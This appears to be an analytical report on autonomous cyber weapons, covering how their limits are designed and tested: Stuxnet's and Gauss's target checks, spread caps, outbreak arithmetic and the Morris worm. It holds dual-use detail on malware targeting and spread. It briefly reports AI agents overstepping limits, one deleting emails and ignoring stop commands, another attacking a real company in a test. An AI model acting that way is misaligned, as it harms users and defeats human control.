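# Limits and Pre-Deployment Testing for Autonomous Cyber Weapons

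## What an autonomous cyber weapon is and why its limits are set before release

An autonomous cyber weapon is offensive software that, after release, selects targets or actions without a person approving each one. The oldest kind is the worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help, following rules its author wrote beforehand. The newest is the AI agent, which uses an AI model to choose and carry out a series of actions toward a goal a person has set. Governments have reason to want both, since software works faster than a human operator and can keep working where no operator can reach it. Australia is investing in such AI-enabled systems, according to the Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force*. The speed and independence of these weapons also make them hard to call back, so most of their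 limits have to be set before release.

### The parts of the weapon

Such a weapon has up to five parts, and a limit can be built into any of them. The means of access, such as an infected USB drive or an email attachment that someone opens, gets the software onto its first machine. The means of spread carries it from there to other machines. Some weapons have no means of spread. IXESHE, a 2009 spying campaign included in the survey of malicious software in *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013), relied on emails aimed at particular victims. Such emails are less reliable than a worm because the victim has to open something, but they let the attacker choose who receives the software.

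The target check tests whether the machine the software is running on is an intended target. The first version of Conficker, a worm that appeared in 2008, skipped computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout. The payload is the part that produces the intended effect, and it may lie idle for months. The Michelangelo virus of 1991, for example, deleted data only on 6 March. Contact with the operator lets a person send the software orders or new code. The operators of Flame, a spying tool discovered in 2012, could send a module that wiped Flame from an infected machine.

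Because the parts are separate, software can reach a machine without attacking it. A bystander system, meaning any computer the software may reach that is not an intended target, can carry a copy whose payload never runs. This is much less harmful than having a disk wiped, but someone still has to find and remove the copy, and copying can itself do damage. The Morris worm of 1988 degraded much of the ARPANET, the internet's forerunner, because it replicated far faster than its author expected, and even a perfect check on its payload would not have reduced the damage.

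### Competing definitions of autonomy

More than a decade of United Nations talks has not settled what an autonomous weapon is (Lundgren and Wood, 2026, *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*). Many governments and campaign groups use a definition close to the US Defense Department's from 2023: a weapon that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The diplomats and officials who wrote such definitions had physical weapons in mind. The 2012 version of the Pentagon's directive excluded cyber systems, and the definition that a UN expert group agreed in 2026 covers only systems that can engage a target lethally, which a disk-wiping program would seldom do.

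Writers on cyber operations have therefore defined autonomy for themselves. Three cases show how their definitions differ: a hacker who types each command, a worm that follows fixed rules, and an AI agent that receives a goal and works out how to reach it.

In *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*, a 2017 paper from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Vignard expects machine learning to separate autonomous weapons from merely automated ones. By that distinction, the worm is automated and the agent is autonomous. Vignard acknowledges that the border is unclear. Automated network defences already respond too quickly for anyone to supervise them as they act, and Vignard asks at what point such a response becomes autonomous but does not answer.

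The legal literature mostly uses a broader definition. *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities under International Law* (Liivoja and Väljataga, 2021) counts a system as autonomous if it can perform some task without real-time interaction with an operator, and it judges each function separately. A worm easily meets this definition. Some hacking tools also meet it in a small way. For example, a scanner that probes a thousand addresses after one command is autonomous in its scanning, even though a person decides what to attack.

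*Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility* (Buchan and Tsagourias, 2020) also describes a continuum. Weapons that run on pre-established algorithms or under human supervision are at the low end, and weapons that learn, adapt and have no communication with a person after launch are at the high end. Its example of the high end is Stuxnet, the worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. Stuxnet fits awkwardly there because, although it had no contact with its operators, it followed rules they had written. The scale combines how much people decided beforehand with whether anyone can intervene later, but setting limits requires answering these two questions separately.

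*Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest and most specific of these cyber definitions. It requires that the system select its own targets from a set and choose its own actions against them, without real-time human approval of each engagement and within an authorisation from a state. The paper counts the 2017 worms NotPetya and WannaCry. It excludes the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid and the SolarWinds compromise, in which attackers reached their victims through a software supplier, because people directed the actions in both. The definition is clear enough, but how the paper applies it is less clear. Its list of eleven operations includes Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign that kept access to American infrastructure for at least five years, but the paper gives no evidence that software rather than people picked the targets.

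| Definition | Hacker typing commands | Worm with fixed rules | AI agent with a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vignard | Not autonomous | Automated | Autonomous |
| Liivoja and Väljataga | Only in functions that run unattended | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Buchan and Tsagourias | Little or none | Limited, though they rate Stuxnet high | High if it adapts and has no contact |
| Nayak and colleagues | Excluded | Included if a state deploys it | Included if a state deploys it |

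A definition that requires a weapon to choose both its targets and its actions also fits worms poorly, since a worm may find its own targets and then do the same thing to each one. An agent that a commander sends against one named network chooses its methods but not its target. A definition that requires a choice of targets or actions covers both cases.

Lundgren and Wood note that, for physical weapons, a broad definition of autonomy puts landmines in the same class as the most sophisticated systems. But they are more critical of definitions that are too strict. If autonomy requires learning in the field, the definition nearly settles the later argument, because nobody could test such a weapon well enough to approve it. A strict definition also lets a government say that it owns no autonomous weapons, which is how Lundgren and Wood read British doctrine of 2017. People concerned with limits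 have another reason to prefer a definition that includes worms, since NotPetya did about $10 billion of damage without machine learning.

### Fixed rules and open goals

Tim McFarland, in his chapter on the concept of autonomy in Liivoja and Väljataga's volume, thinks that the worm only appears to choose its targets. Suppose it is programmed to damage any machine that matches a certain description and otherwise to keep looking. The programmer selected the targets when writing the description, and the worm searches for matches. On this account, autonomy is a form of control that people apply in advance instead of in real time.

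The point can be put a little more formally. A fixed-rule weapon contains a rule *f* that takes the properties of a machine *m* and returns an action. The machines it harms are those that it can reach and for which *f*(*m*) is "attack". Anyone who holds the code can work out *f*(*m*) for any machine they can describe. What they usually lack is a list of the machines within reach. (Some worms add an element of chance, but then the author knows the odds.)

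So a fixed-rule weapon is predictable in principle but can still surprise everyone in practice. Nayak and colleagues score predictability from 0, where the state releasing the weapon cannot foresee how it will select targets, to 1, where that state can list the targets in advance. They give Stuxnet 0.55, NotPetya 0.15 and WannaCry 0.10. These scores are illustrative judgements, so their exact values mean little, but their order is instructive. All three worms ran on fixed rules, and Stuxnet, which had a narrow description of its target, scores well above the other two.

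Nobody has an AI agent's *f* in a form they can read. The agent's next action depends on its goal, its instructions and everything it has encountered so far in that operation, and no line of code specifies when it will attack one machine and leave another alone. Testers can run the agent many times to see what it tends to do, but they cannot write out its choices beforehand, as they could for the worm on a known network.

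In *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law*, Saito, Godsoe and Phan (2026) call this difference "goal-specification granularity", meaning how much of the decision-making a person fixes when configuring and launching a system. Someone who lays a mine fixes nearly all of it. A volunteer hacker who approves every step an agent proposes fixes little at launch but makes the decisions along the way. A hacker who sets a broad goal for a team of agents and walks away neither fixes the decisions at launch nor makes them later, so the system generates the decisions that cause the harm. The paper is about whether that last hacker takes a direct part in hostilities and so loses a civilian's protection from attack, but the measure is just as useful for judging what a limit has to cover. Saito, Godsoe and Phan found that none of the technical AI governance instruments they examined records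 it.

McFarland would object to too sharp a distinction between worms and agents. He argues that software that adapts or learns still follows higher-level rules that people gave it, so its behaviour represents the operator's intent. This is a persuasive account of responsibility, but it is less help in predicting what the weapon will do, because an operator can be answerable for a choice that nobody could have foreseen. McFarland also notes that people tend to reserve the word "autonomous" for systems whose exact steps they cannot foresee.

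People usually don't check those choices as they arise, either. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) found that only 17.0% of the offensive agent systems it reviewed kept some form of human approval, compared with 85.7% of the defensive ones.

### Why the limits come early

An operator who has lost contact with a weapon cannot correct it. Sometimes the loss of contact is planned, because the target is on a network with no outside connection, as Stuxnet's was. Vignard adds that when a weapon, whether physical or software, is out of contact, its operators cannot tell whether it is working properly or whether an adversary has tampered with it.

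Contact with the weapon may also be useless because events move too fast. Nayak and colleagues measure this as the time between an action becoming visible to the state that released the weapon and the action becoming irreversible. If an action is already irreversible when it becomes visible, a working link to the operator does not help. Requiring approval would restore control, but Liivoja and Väljataga observe that an operator who second-guesses the system at every step defeats the purpose of having it. Speed is also a problem when automated systems interact. Vignard recalls two online booksellers whose pricing programs reacted to each other until a textbook worth less than $40 was priced at over $23 million, though neither program had malfunctioned. Two weapons, or a weapon and an automated defence, could escalate in the same way before anyone noticed.

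The makers may also never have seen the network the software will enter. Raymond and colleagues imagine software that is meant to shut down a munitions factory's industrial controls but accidentally shuts off a hospital's power control system. A limit can prevent this only if its author knew enough to tell the two systems apart, and Raymond and colleagues write that control "is only as good as the intelligence informing its development". Before release, the makers know least about where the software will end up, but they have no better time to set its limits, because after release it can lose contact with them and act in milliseconds.

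### What malicious software since 1982 shows about limits

Limits of this kind are older than cyber warfare. Raymond and colleagues examined 18 pieces of malware, from Elk Cloner, a 1982 Apple II virus, to Flame in 2012, and recorded the controls in each. The most basic is a check for an earlier infection, which they first observed in the Stoned virus of 1987. Later specimens check the operating system, language settings or date. Melissa, which spread by email in 1999, sent itself to only 50 entries in each victim's address book. The Welchia worm had an expiry date of 1 January 2004, after which it was set to stop spreading or acting.

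The survey shows that such controls are technically ordinary, but it provides much less evidence that they protect anyone. Most of the specimens came from vandals and criminals, and many of the controls served the attacker. For example, Stoned checked for an earlier infection to avoid overwriting data it had saved. The survey also does not measure how often the controls worked. The Morris worm checked for existing copies of itself, but its author had it ignore the result about one time in seven to make it harder to remove, and he had not tested it enough to learn what would happen.

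Raymond and colleagues sort the controls by who makes the judgement. A passive control relies on the software's own logic, such as checking the date or looking for a particular device. An active control leaves the decision to someone outside, who sends a command or a code update. A hybrid control combines the two, for instance by checking the machine first and contacting the operator only if the machine matches the target. They also arrange controls by what they act on: physical location, hardware, software and network settings, the identity of the user, and at the top the people in command. The sorting is not always consistent, since they class a counter that stops the software after a fixed number of copies as active, although it needs no outside operator.

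They then match controls to four unwanted effects. Two affect bystanders: infecting the wrong machine and running the payload on it. To prevent the first, they suggest leaving out self-replication. To prevent the second, they suggest letting the payload run only on an outside command or only on machines that match a known target configuration. The other two effects, disclosure of the flaw the weapon exploits and discovery of who sent it, are problems for the attacker. They warn that a very precise target check, though it protects bystanders, may give clues to the weapon's origin and purpose. A state that wants to deny an attack therefore has a motive to check less precisely.

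### Limits from design and limits for one deployment

Anyone approving a weapon also needs to know when each limit was fixed. Some limits are part of the design, such as whether the software can copy itself, whether its payload destroys data or only blocks access to it, and whether it has an off switch (a signal or condition that makes released software stop). Others are set for a single deployment, including the scope (the stated set of systems the operation may affect and actions it may take), the expiry date, and the list of actions that need a person's approval. The deployment limits depend on the design. For example, an expiry date works only if the program can check the date.

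Traditional weapons are designed and deployed at close to the same time. Offensive cyber tools are generally bespoke and made for a single use, according to Liivoja and Väljataga, so one team can fit the design to the target. A general-purpose AI model, by contrast, is trained for many uses with no particular target in mind, so nearly all the limits specific to an operation have to be set when an agent built on that model is deployed. An instructed limit is one that the agent is told to respect but could break. An enforced limit is imposed from outside the agent, such as a missing network connection or a withheld permission.

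Saito and colleagues recount a civilian mishap that shows why the form of a limit matters. In February 2026 a user told an agent running on the OpenClaw framework to review an inbox and suggest deletions, but to delete nothing by itself. The agent lost that instruction when the system condensed its working record. It began deleting emails and ignored repeated commands to stop until the user shut down the process. Read-only access to the mailbox would have prevented the deletions even after the agent lost the instruction.

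For the target check, the designers decide which properties of a machine the software can test. The planners of an operation then supply the values to test for, based on whatever they have learned about the intended target.

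## Checking that the machine is the intended target

A target check compares the machine the software has reached with the planners' description of the target, such as the make of its equipment, the programs on it or the network it belongs to. The check may require every property to match, or it may add up points for each resemblance. If the machine passes, the payload runs; otherwise, the software may lie idle, look for other machines or delete itself.

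The designers also have to decide what the software does when the result is unclear, for instance because it cannot read one of the properties. This can happen on a well-protected target or on an unrelated computer. Software that treats an unreadable property as a mismatch will miss some targets, but it will not attack a machine it has failed to identify.

### What Stuxnet looked for

Stuxnet's target check is unusually well documented because several teams analyzed the code. The target was Iran's plant at Natanz, where thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges, piped together in groups called cascades, enrich uranium. Small industrial computers called controllers run the valves and motors. Engineers program the controllers from ordinary Windows computers, and Stuxnet spread among such computers to find one that programmed the right controllers.

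An early version of Stuxnet was circulating by November 2007. *Stuxnet 0.5*, by McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues at the security company Symantec, reports that this version read the labels engineers had given to each valve and sensor. The labels had to match the naming scheme and layout at Natanz, where each cascade had 164 centrifuges in 15 stages. The software then scored up to 18 cascades by how well their equipment matched and prepared its attack for the six with the highest scores. It repeated the check whenever an engineer reprogrammed the controller. After a match, the payload waited for the plant to reach steady operation, which could take about 30 days.

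The June 2009 version that made Stuxnet famous identified its target by hardware and behaviour instead of labels. According to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* of 2011, it checked for one type of Siemens controller, a particular communications module and at least 33 frequency converters from one or both of two manufacturers. Frequency converters set the speed of motors, and water systems and gas pipelines use them too, so the software also monitored how the motors ran. The payload began to change their speeds only after logging enough readings between 807 and 1,210 hertz, which took about 13 days at the expected rate.

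When one controller completed this watching period, the software immediately started the attack on the other infected controllers on the same network, even if they had not completed it themselves. Those controllers had passed the hardware check, but the evidence about how the motors were running came from the first controller.

### Which of Stuxnet's limits worked

The makers combined the target check with limits on how far and how long the worm could spread.

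| Limit in the later version | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Target check | Right hardware, then about 13 days of the right motor speeds | No known physical damage outside Natanz |
| Infection counter | The copy on a USB drive deletes itself after infecting three computers | Limited each drive but not the whole outbreak |
| Age limit | An infection older than 21 days does not spread to new drives | Left the network routes open |
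| Expiry date | No new infections after 24 June 2012 | Came two years after the worm's discovery |

By 29 September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran, and had seen traffic from more than 155 countries. The count leaves out machines that could not reach the operators' servers. Symantec also traced 12,000 infections, spread across 1,800 network domains, back to ten initial infections at five organisations that all had a presence in Iran.

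In *To Kill a Centrifuge*, the control-systems specialist Ralph Langner (2013) argues that Stuxnet escaped by spreading as designed, not through the programming error that is popularly blamed. It never tried random internet addresses and moved only between computers that shared a trusted network or a USB drive. But these trusted connections extended much further than the plant, because contractors at Natanz carried infected laptops to their other clients, and remote connections then took the worm between continents. Stuxnet also reported the names and addresses of infected machines to its operators, from which Langner concludes that they expected and accepted this spread.

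Stuxnet's target check did much better. Rovner (2017) notes in *Are Cyber Weapons Too Dangerous to Use?* that NotPetya, which had no such check, did real damage to third parties. Rovner and the computer scientist Tyler Moore also looked for lasting effects of Stuxnet on how people, firms and states used the internet. They found few, though they call their data incomplete.

Still, 100,000 infections without a known accident are weaker evidence for the check than they seem. A computer with no link to a Siemens controller could not have set off the payload, however careless the check was, and Langner writes that there is no information on how many controllers Stuxnet infected. Even the damage at Natanz is uncertain. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, bases its estimate on international inspectors'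 quarterly counts of cascades. A loss of 1,000 centrifuges would be about six cascades, or more than a tenth of the plant's peak number. Langner cautions that the problems in the 2009 inspection reports could in theory have had another cause.

The check also did not cover all of the code. The makers had disabled parts of the older attack but left them in the later version. Symantec found that this remnant could copy inactive code onto a different family of controllers when an engineer updated them, without first checking for particular equipment. If such a controller held a data block with the same number as one of Stuxnet's, the worm could change three bytes of it and perhaps disrupt the process. Symantec describes this as a possibility and reports no such accident, but a review of the main check alone would miss this kind of flaw.

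The older version's expiry date looks more purposeful than the later version's. The older version stopped spreading on 4 July 2009, twelve days after the makers compiled its successor. Neither expiry date could remove code already on a controller, and Langner found that the attackers had no technical means of calling off the attack.

### The argument that cyber weapons can discriminate

Stuxnet is the main evidence for the view that attackers can confine a cyber weapon to its target. Fanelli and Conti (2012), writing from US Cyber Command, applied a framework of target attributes and control measures to Stuxnet in *A methodology for cyber operations targeting and control of collateral damage*. They concluded that attackers can focus effects on the desired targets while greatly reducing harm to others.

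Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin set two conditions in their 2017 paper, *Limiting the Undesired Impact of Cyber Weapons*. Attackers must be able to direct the weapon at explicitly designated targets, and the weapon must minimize significant harm to everyone else.

To meet the first condition, the software has to compare the machine it has reached with a baseline supplied by the planners, ideally down to the serial numbers of components. Planners may have to spy on the target first, for example to learn whether it is a virtual machine that shares hardware with other people's virtual machines. A weapon that works without contact with its operators may have to gather some of this information itself. Bellovin, Landau and Lin add that the way a weapon spreads must not cause major disruption to bystanders. In their view, the Morris worm fails this test and Stuxnet passes it easily.

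One study of attacks on Estonia, Georgia, Iran and the film company Sony finds that none did significant damage beyond its target. Only Stuxnet, the attack on Iran, is good evidence about autonomous weapons, because it had to recognise its target without help. In Estonia and Georgia, the attackers chose which sites to flood with traffic, and at Sony they spent months inside the network planning what to destroy. Few attackers can match the resources of Stuxnet's makers, who probably rehearsed on real centrifuges.

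The security specialist Dave Aitel (2016), in *A Peer Review of the Latest Bellovin Paper on Cyber Weapons*, objects that a draft of the article defined cyber weapons to include software that steals data as well as software that destroys it. He asks whether the spying tool Gauss would count. The published article kept the broad definition but gave theft and damage separate names. The difference matters for a target check because a spy may need to enter many machines to learn which ones are interesting, whereas a destructive payload has to confirm its target before it runs.

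Aitel also doubts that targets are as definite as the draft assumed. "People who visit a certain website" is a clear target, but nobody knows in advance who or how many they are. Internet addresses are less definite than physical locations because networks translate and reassign them, and several people can use one at once. He does think software can be selective, and considers complex automated decisions central to a modern toolkit, if only because they help attackers stay hidden. But he argues that the outcome is probabilistic, so the size of the error has to be worked out.

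### Counting the wrong machines

Suppose the software reaches *N* bystander systems, and each has a probability *f* of passing the target check by mistake. The expected number of wrong activations is *N* × *f*. With 100,000 systems and a false-match probability of 1 in 10,000, the expected number is ten. If the errors are independent, the chance of no wrong activations is about 1 in 22,000.

With a second check, the expected number of wrong activations is *N* × *f* × *q*, where *N* is the number of bystander machines, *f* is the share of them that wrongly pass the first check, and *q* is the share of those that also pass the second. If the second check also passes 1 bystander in 10,000, and its errors are independent of the first's, the combined probability is 1 in 100 million and the expected number drops to 0.001. But machines that resemble the target in one way tend to resemble it in others,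 so *q* will usually be higher than 1 in 10,000, and the expected number will be proportionally higher.

Suppose the ten false matches are all factories that bought the same standard control system as the target, and the second check looks at the version of the control software. The supplier installed the same version almost everywhere, so *q*, the chance that a false match also passes the second check, is perhaps 0.9, and the expected number of false matches falls only from ten to nine. A third check on another part of the standard package would do no better.

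Other plants often resemble the target. According to Langner, all modern plants use standard control architectures, with products from just a handful of vendors per industry. A further check is therefore most useful when it tests something that can differ between plants with the same standard system. Stuxnet's later version did this reasonably well, since it checked not only the hardware a plant had bought but also, over 13 days, how the plant ran its motors.

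Shared configurations also change how the errors are distributed. If the 100,000 bystander systems belong to 100 fleets of 1,000 identical machines, and each fleet has a 1 in 10,000 chance of matching, the expected number of wrong activations is still ten. But in about 99 releases out of 100, no bystander system is attacked, and in the other, the software attacks 1,000 at once. An official who looked only at the average, or at a clean record from earlier releases, would have no warning of this.

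### When the description is out of date

A stricter check lowers the chance of hitting a bystander but raises the chance of missing the target, especially if the target has changed since the planners studied it. Stuxnet's older attack was fitted so closely to Natanz that, in Langner's judgement, any configuration change could have made it ineffective, or crashed the program and exposed it. Iran later changed the number of centrifuges and stages per cascade. Missing a changed target is the safer failure for bystanders, since an outdated description of an unusual plant most likely matches nothing.

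Other descriptions fail dangerously, by matching the wrong machine. When a target stops using a network address, someone else may start using it, and the check will then match their machine. Bellovin, Landau and Lin warn that servers' addresses change when owners replace machines or rearrange networks, so even a national register of protected addresses would be an unreliable defence. Names carry the same risk. In 2026 an AI model attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target in a test.

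Planners should therefore prefer to identify a machine by properties it would lose if it stopped being a legitimate target. A plant that no longer runs centrifuges no longer produces the motor readings that Stuxnet's later version waited for, but its address and name might stay the same. The timing of the check also matters. The older version repeated its check after each reprogramming, so it did not rely on what it had found when it arrived.

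### Machines that soldiers and civilians share

An attack can harm the wrong people even when the check correctly identifies the target. Bellovin, Landau and Lin give the example of a mail server that belongs to an enemy's foreign ministry but also carries the health ministry's mail. The check would confirm that this is the intended server, and the attack would cut off both ministries' mail. To foresee that, the planners need to know who depends on the machine, which they cannot always learn by examining it.

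An attack that damages a computer without destroying it can do more harm to neighbouring systems than one that destroys it. Their owners may have prepared for a lost connection but not for one that delivers late or corrupted data, and the systems may go on working with bad information. A payload that only alters data could therefore do more harm to civilians than one that shuts the machine down, even though it looks more restrained.

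One way to protect hospitals and similar bodies would be to mark their systems, through published lists of addresses or a special file that weapons look for. Bellovin, Landau and Lin raise serious objections to this idea. An army could put the hospital file on its own computers, and looking for the file could reveal the intrusion. They also leave open what the software should do when its intelligence indicates a military target but the file indicates a hospital. If the software treated this conflict as an unclear result and withheld the payload, it would protect patients but also reward armies that misuse the file.

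Aitel favours watermarking in general but thinks a special file in a known location would give attackers away. He asks whether it would make more sense to defend the systems that nobody should attack, or to disconnect them from outside networks. This is good advice for a hospital's own network, and it does not depend on the attacker's restraint. It is less useful to civilians who share a server with the military, because the server remains a target however well they defend their own machines.

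### Gauss and the reuse of captured code

Researchers could read Stuxnet's code and quickly worked out what it targeted. In *On Gauss* (2012), the cryptographer Matthew Green presumes that this led the designers of Gauss to encrypt their payload.

Gauss was a spying tool that spread in the Middle East and mainly captured banking data, but it also carried an encrypted payload on infected USB drives. Kaspersky's *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, published in August 2012 by the security company that discovered Gauss, describes how the payload is unlocked. The software collects the names of certain folders on the machine and puts them through a calculation that is easy to run but impractical to reverse. It then compares the result with a stored value, which lets it recognise the right names without containing them. If the two values match, the software uses the same names to produce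 the key that decrypts the payload.

Gauss has a firmer limit than Stuxnet. Someone who edits the code can delete an ordinary target check, which only tells the program to hold the payload back. Deleting the check in Gauss does not unlock the payload, because the wrong machine still cannot produce the key, even if its configuration nearly matches the target's. But the key depends on the machine's configuration, not on who owns it, so a bystander's machine with the same folder names would also unlock the payload. And if the target's administrators renamed the relevant folder, the payload would no longer open there.

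The lock also kept researchers out. Kaspersky tried millions of combinations without success and asked the public for help. It knew only that one of the names began with an unusual character, such as an Arabic or Hebrew letter or the symbol "~". Green thought the lock would probably work very well but had a weakness. The software repeats its one-way calculation 10,000 times for each guess, but graphics processors that anyone can rent can do that quickly. A determined search through possible names, or luck, might therefore find the key. In Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption*, a Kaspersky researcher predicted that the payload would come to light but that the exact configuration the attackers wanted might not.

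Until someone finds the key, nobody can reuse Gauss's payload, and defenders cannot learn what it does or which machines are at risk. A bystander who finds Gauss on a computer therefore cannot tell how close it came to doing harm. Outsiders also cannot test how well the check distinguishes the target from similar machines.

Bellovin, Landau and Lin recommend encrypting the payload so that it can be unlocked only on a machine with the target's configuration, which would stop others from reusing a captured weapon. They also suggest that the attacker disclose the flaws the weapon exploited, once it has served its purpose, so that potential victims can repair them. Encryption can protect the payload, but the means of access has to work on every machine along the way, so others can study it wherever they find it. Disclosure lets owners repair the flaws, but many do not install repairs, and attackers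 study each repair to find the flaw behind it.

Aitel considers the danger of reuse unproven. He asked in 2016 whether anyone had built another Stuxnet from the original code, and whether the publication of source code from Hacking Team, a spyware seller, had led to anything. Some of Stuxnet's methods were already in circulation. According to Symantec, a criminal program exploited the USB flaw Stuxnet used in November 2008, well before any known version of Stuxnet did, and a magazine described the printer flaw it used in April 2009. Aitel's *A review of Bellovin/Landau/Lin's paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016), a blog version of the same criticism, proposes a narrower rule called NOBUS ("nobody but us"), under which whoever inserts a backdoor should, where possible, make it usable by no one else.

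Later evidence only partly answers Aitel. The 2017 article cites IRONGATE, control-system malware that appears to reuse several of Stuxnet's techniques, and leaked documents about a CIA programme for reusing other people's malware. WannaCry and NotPetya then spread around the world using tools that, according to Rovner, might have been stolen from the US National Security Agency. If so, reuse has done enormous harm, but the tools leaked from their maker rather than being recovered from a victim's machine. Locking a payload to its target would not prevent this kind of reuse, because the thieves would have the unlocked original.

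Aitel also asks why proliferation should worry anyone if precise weapons are so hard to make. Langner's analysis suggests that copycats don't need precision. Attackers who care more about scale than reliability could use Stuxnet's methods against power stations or chemical plants, where many sites use the same standard equipment. They would have no reason to copy the narrow target check, because it would only reduce the number of victims.

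## Limiting how far the software spreads

A target check cannot prevent the harm that the software does to bystander systems just by copying itself. Limits on spread reduce this harm. Most of these limits are easy to program, but choosing the right numbers is hard.

### Five ways to limit spread

The strictest limit is to give the software no ability to copy itself. People then have to deliver it to each target by breaking in, by email or by hand, so they need to know where the target is and have a way to reach it. This usually keeps the number of infected machines small, but Baiardi and Sammartino point out in *Cyber Weapons as Components of Weapon Systems* that an attacker who hides a weapon in a supplier's product often reaches far more machines than the intended targets.

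Software that copies itself can cap how many copies it makes from each machine. The software only has to count, but planners need to know how often an attempt succeeds before they can choose a safe number. The cap applies to each machine separately, so the total can keep growing, as it did with Stuxnet's counter on USB drives. *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (2010) notes that such a cap need not slow a worm much.

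A cap on generations limits the length of a chain of copies. In the version Baiardi and Sammartino describe, each copy carries a counter and passes a lower number to the copies it makes, until the counter runs out and copying stops. Planners have to know how many steps away the target is, because the software won't reach it if the cap is too low. With a high cap, the software can spread to many machines. If each machine makes three copies, ten generations after the first machine could infect up to 88,573 machines in total, while two generations could infect at most 13.

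Planners can also limit which networks the software enters by listing either the addresses where it may spread or those where it may not. A list of permitted networks is safer, because the software then stays out of any network the planners forgot. Two worms in the survey by Raymond and colleagues used lists of forbidden addresses instead. MyDoom, an email worm of 2004, avoided certain domains, and the first version of Conficker avoided Ukrainian addresses. Both kinds of list require the software to identify where it is, and network addresses are an imperfect guide to that. Networks also cross borders, so software confined to one company may still reach that company's offices abroad.

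Finally, a rate limit restricts how many times an hour a machine tries to spread the software. To set it, planners need to know how much traffic the weakest network along the way can carry. It gives people more time to react, but does not reduce the number of machines the software can eventually reach.

Baiardi and Sammartino observe that attackers usually don't limit the number of copies when they lack accurate information about the targets or the paths to them. Attackers have reason to avoid a low limit, which might stop the software before it reaches its target, but this leaves the weapon least restricted when they know the least about where it will go.

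### The arithmetic of an outbreak

Suppose each copy makes at most *k* attempts to infect another machine, and each attempt succeeds with probability *p*. If every copy uses all its attempts, each produces *R* = *k* × *p* new infections on average. One release then infects an average of 1 + *R* + *R*² + … machines, counting the first. If *R* is below 1, this sum is 1/(1 − *R*). If *R* is above 1, each generation is on average larger than the last, and the software can keep spreading until it runs out of vulnerable machines.

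With *k* = 3 and *p* = 0.3, *R* is 0.9 and the average outbreak is ten machines. Raising *p* to 0.4 increases *R* to 1.2, and the average outbreak is no longer bounded.

| *p*, with *k* = 3 | *R* | Average number of machines infected | Chance that growth continues until machines run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.4 | None |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 2.5 | None |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 10 | None |
| 0.33 | 0.99 | 100 | None |
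| 0.4 | 1.2 | No bound | 44% |

When *R* is close to 1, a small mistake about *p* makes a large difference to the average outbreak, which is ten times as large at *p* = 0.33 as at *p* = 0.3. Outbreak size also varies widely between releases. At *p* = 0.3, about a third of releases never leave the first machine, but roughly 1 in 70 infects 100 machines or more. At *p* = 0.4, more than half of releases die out on their own, so seeing one or two die out would not show that the cap was safe.

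Defenders can use the same arithmetic. In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi use it to derive a strategy for stopping a worm early. In their model, *k* is the number of addresses an infected machine may scan, and *p* is the share of addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. If *p* is 1 in 10,000, a network that cuts off every machine before its 10,000th scan keeps *R* below 1. A network's owner can estimate *p* by surveying its machines, but a weapon's makers often cannot, because the machines belong to other people.

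The Morris worm of 1988 shows how much the share of vulnerable machines, *p*, can vary between sites. *Computer Security*, a report for Congress by the US General Accounting Office (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989), cites an estimate that the worm infected 10% of the machines at MIT. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) reports that it infected between a third and a half of the more than 120 machines at one research centre. The University of Pennsylvania logged 210 attempts by the worm to infect its machines in 12 hours, but none of the targeted machines was vulnerable. This share also keeps changing as owners install repairs.

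An average over all networks can therefore understate the risk on some of them. Suppose that *p* is 0.1 on 95% of networks and 0.8 on the other 5%, where all the machines are alike. The average *p* is 0.135, which gives an *R* of about 0.4 when *k* = 3. But on the uniform networks *R* is 2.4, so software that gets into one of them can spread through most of its machines.

Software that can spread in several ways has a separate *k* and *p* for each, and *R* is the sum of the products. Suppose it makes three attempts by email, each with a 0.2 chance of success, and 20 through shared logins, each with a 0.1 chance. Email contributes 0.6 to *R* and the logins contribute 2. Blocking email entirely would still leave *R* at 2, so a cap has to count the copies made by all routes together.

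A rate limit makes each generation take longer but does not change *R*. With *R* = 2, one infected machine leads to about 8,000 infections in total after twelve generations, which takes half a day at one generation an hour and twelve days at one a day. The extra time helps only if someone notices the outbreak. *Bending the Curve* (2026), a paper on ransomware, says that responders track both how quickly an infection produces others and how long they take to recognise it. A slower worm may take longer to recognise, which would use up some of the time gained.

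### The Morris worm

Robert Morris, a first-year graduate student at Cornell, released his worm on 2 November 1988. According to the Second Circuit's ruling on his appeal, *United States v. Morris* (1991), he meant to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He wanted the worm to spread widely while taking up little of each computer's time, so he limited the number of copies on each machine but not the number of machines it could infect.

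Robert Morris had his worm ignore one in seven reports of an existing copy because he feared that administrators would defeat it by faking those reports. He also expected people to shut their computers down every week or two, which would clear any accumulated copies. But he underestimated how often copies would try the same machine. According to Spafford, one computer at the University of Chicago logged over 225 attempts from Cornell in less than eight hours. If all of them had reached the check, the one-in-seven rule would have added about 32 copies.

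Spafford's analysis of the code describes the rule a little differently, with one copy in seven never looking for others. He thinks this was probably the main cause of the overload, but he also found two other faults. A copy that was due to quit spent considerable effort guessing passwords before it did so. The check could also fail on a heavily loaded machine, so the limit worked worst on the machines that already had too many copies. At the University of Utah, the load on one machine, normally below 10, reached 100 within about an hour.

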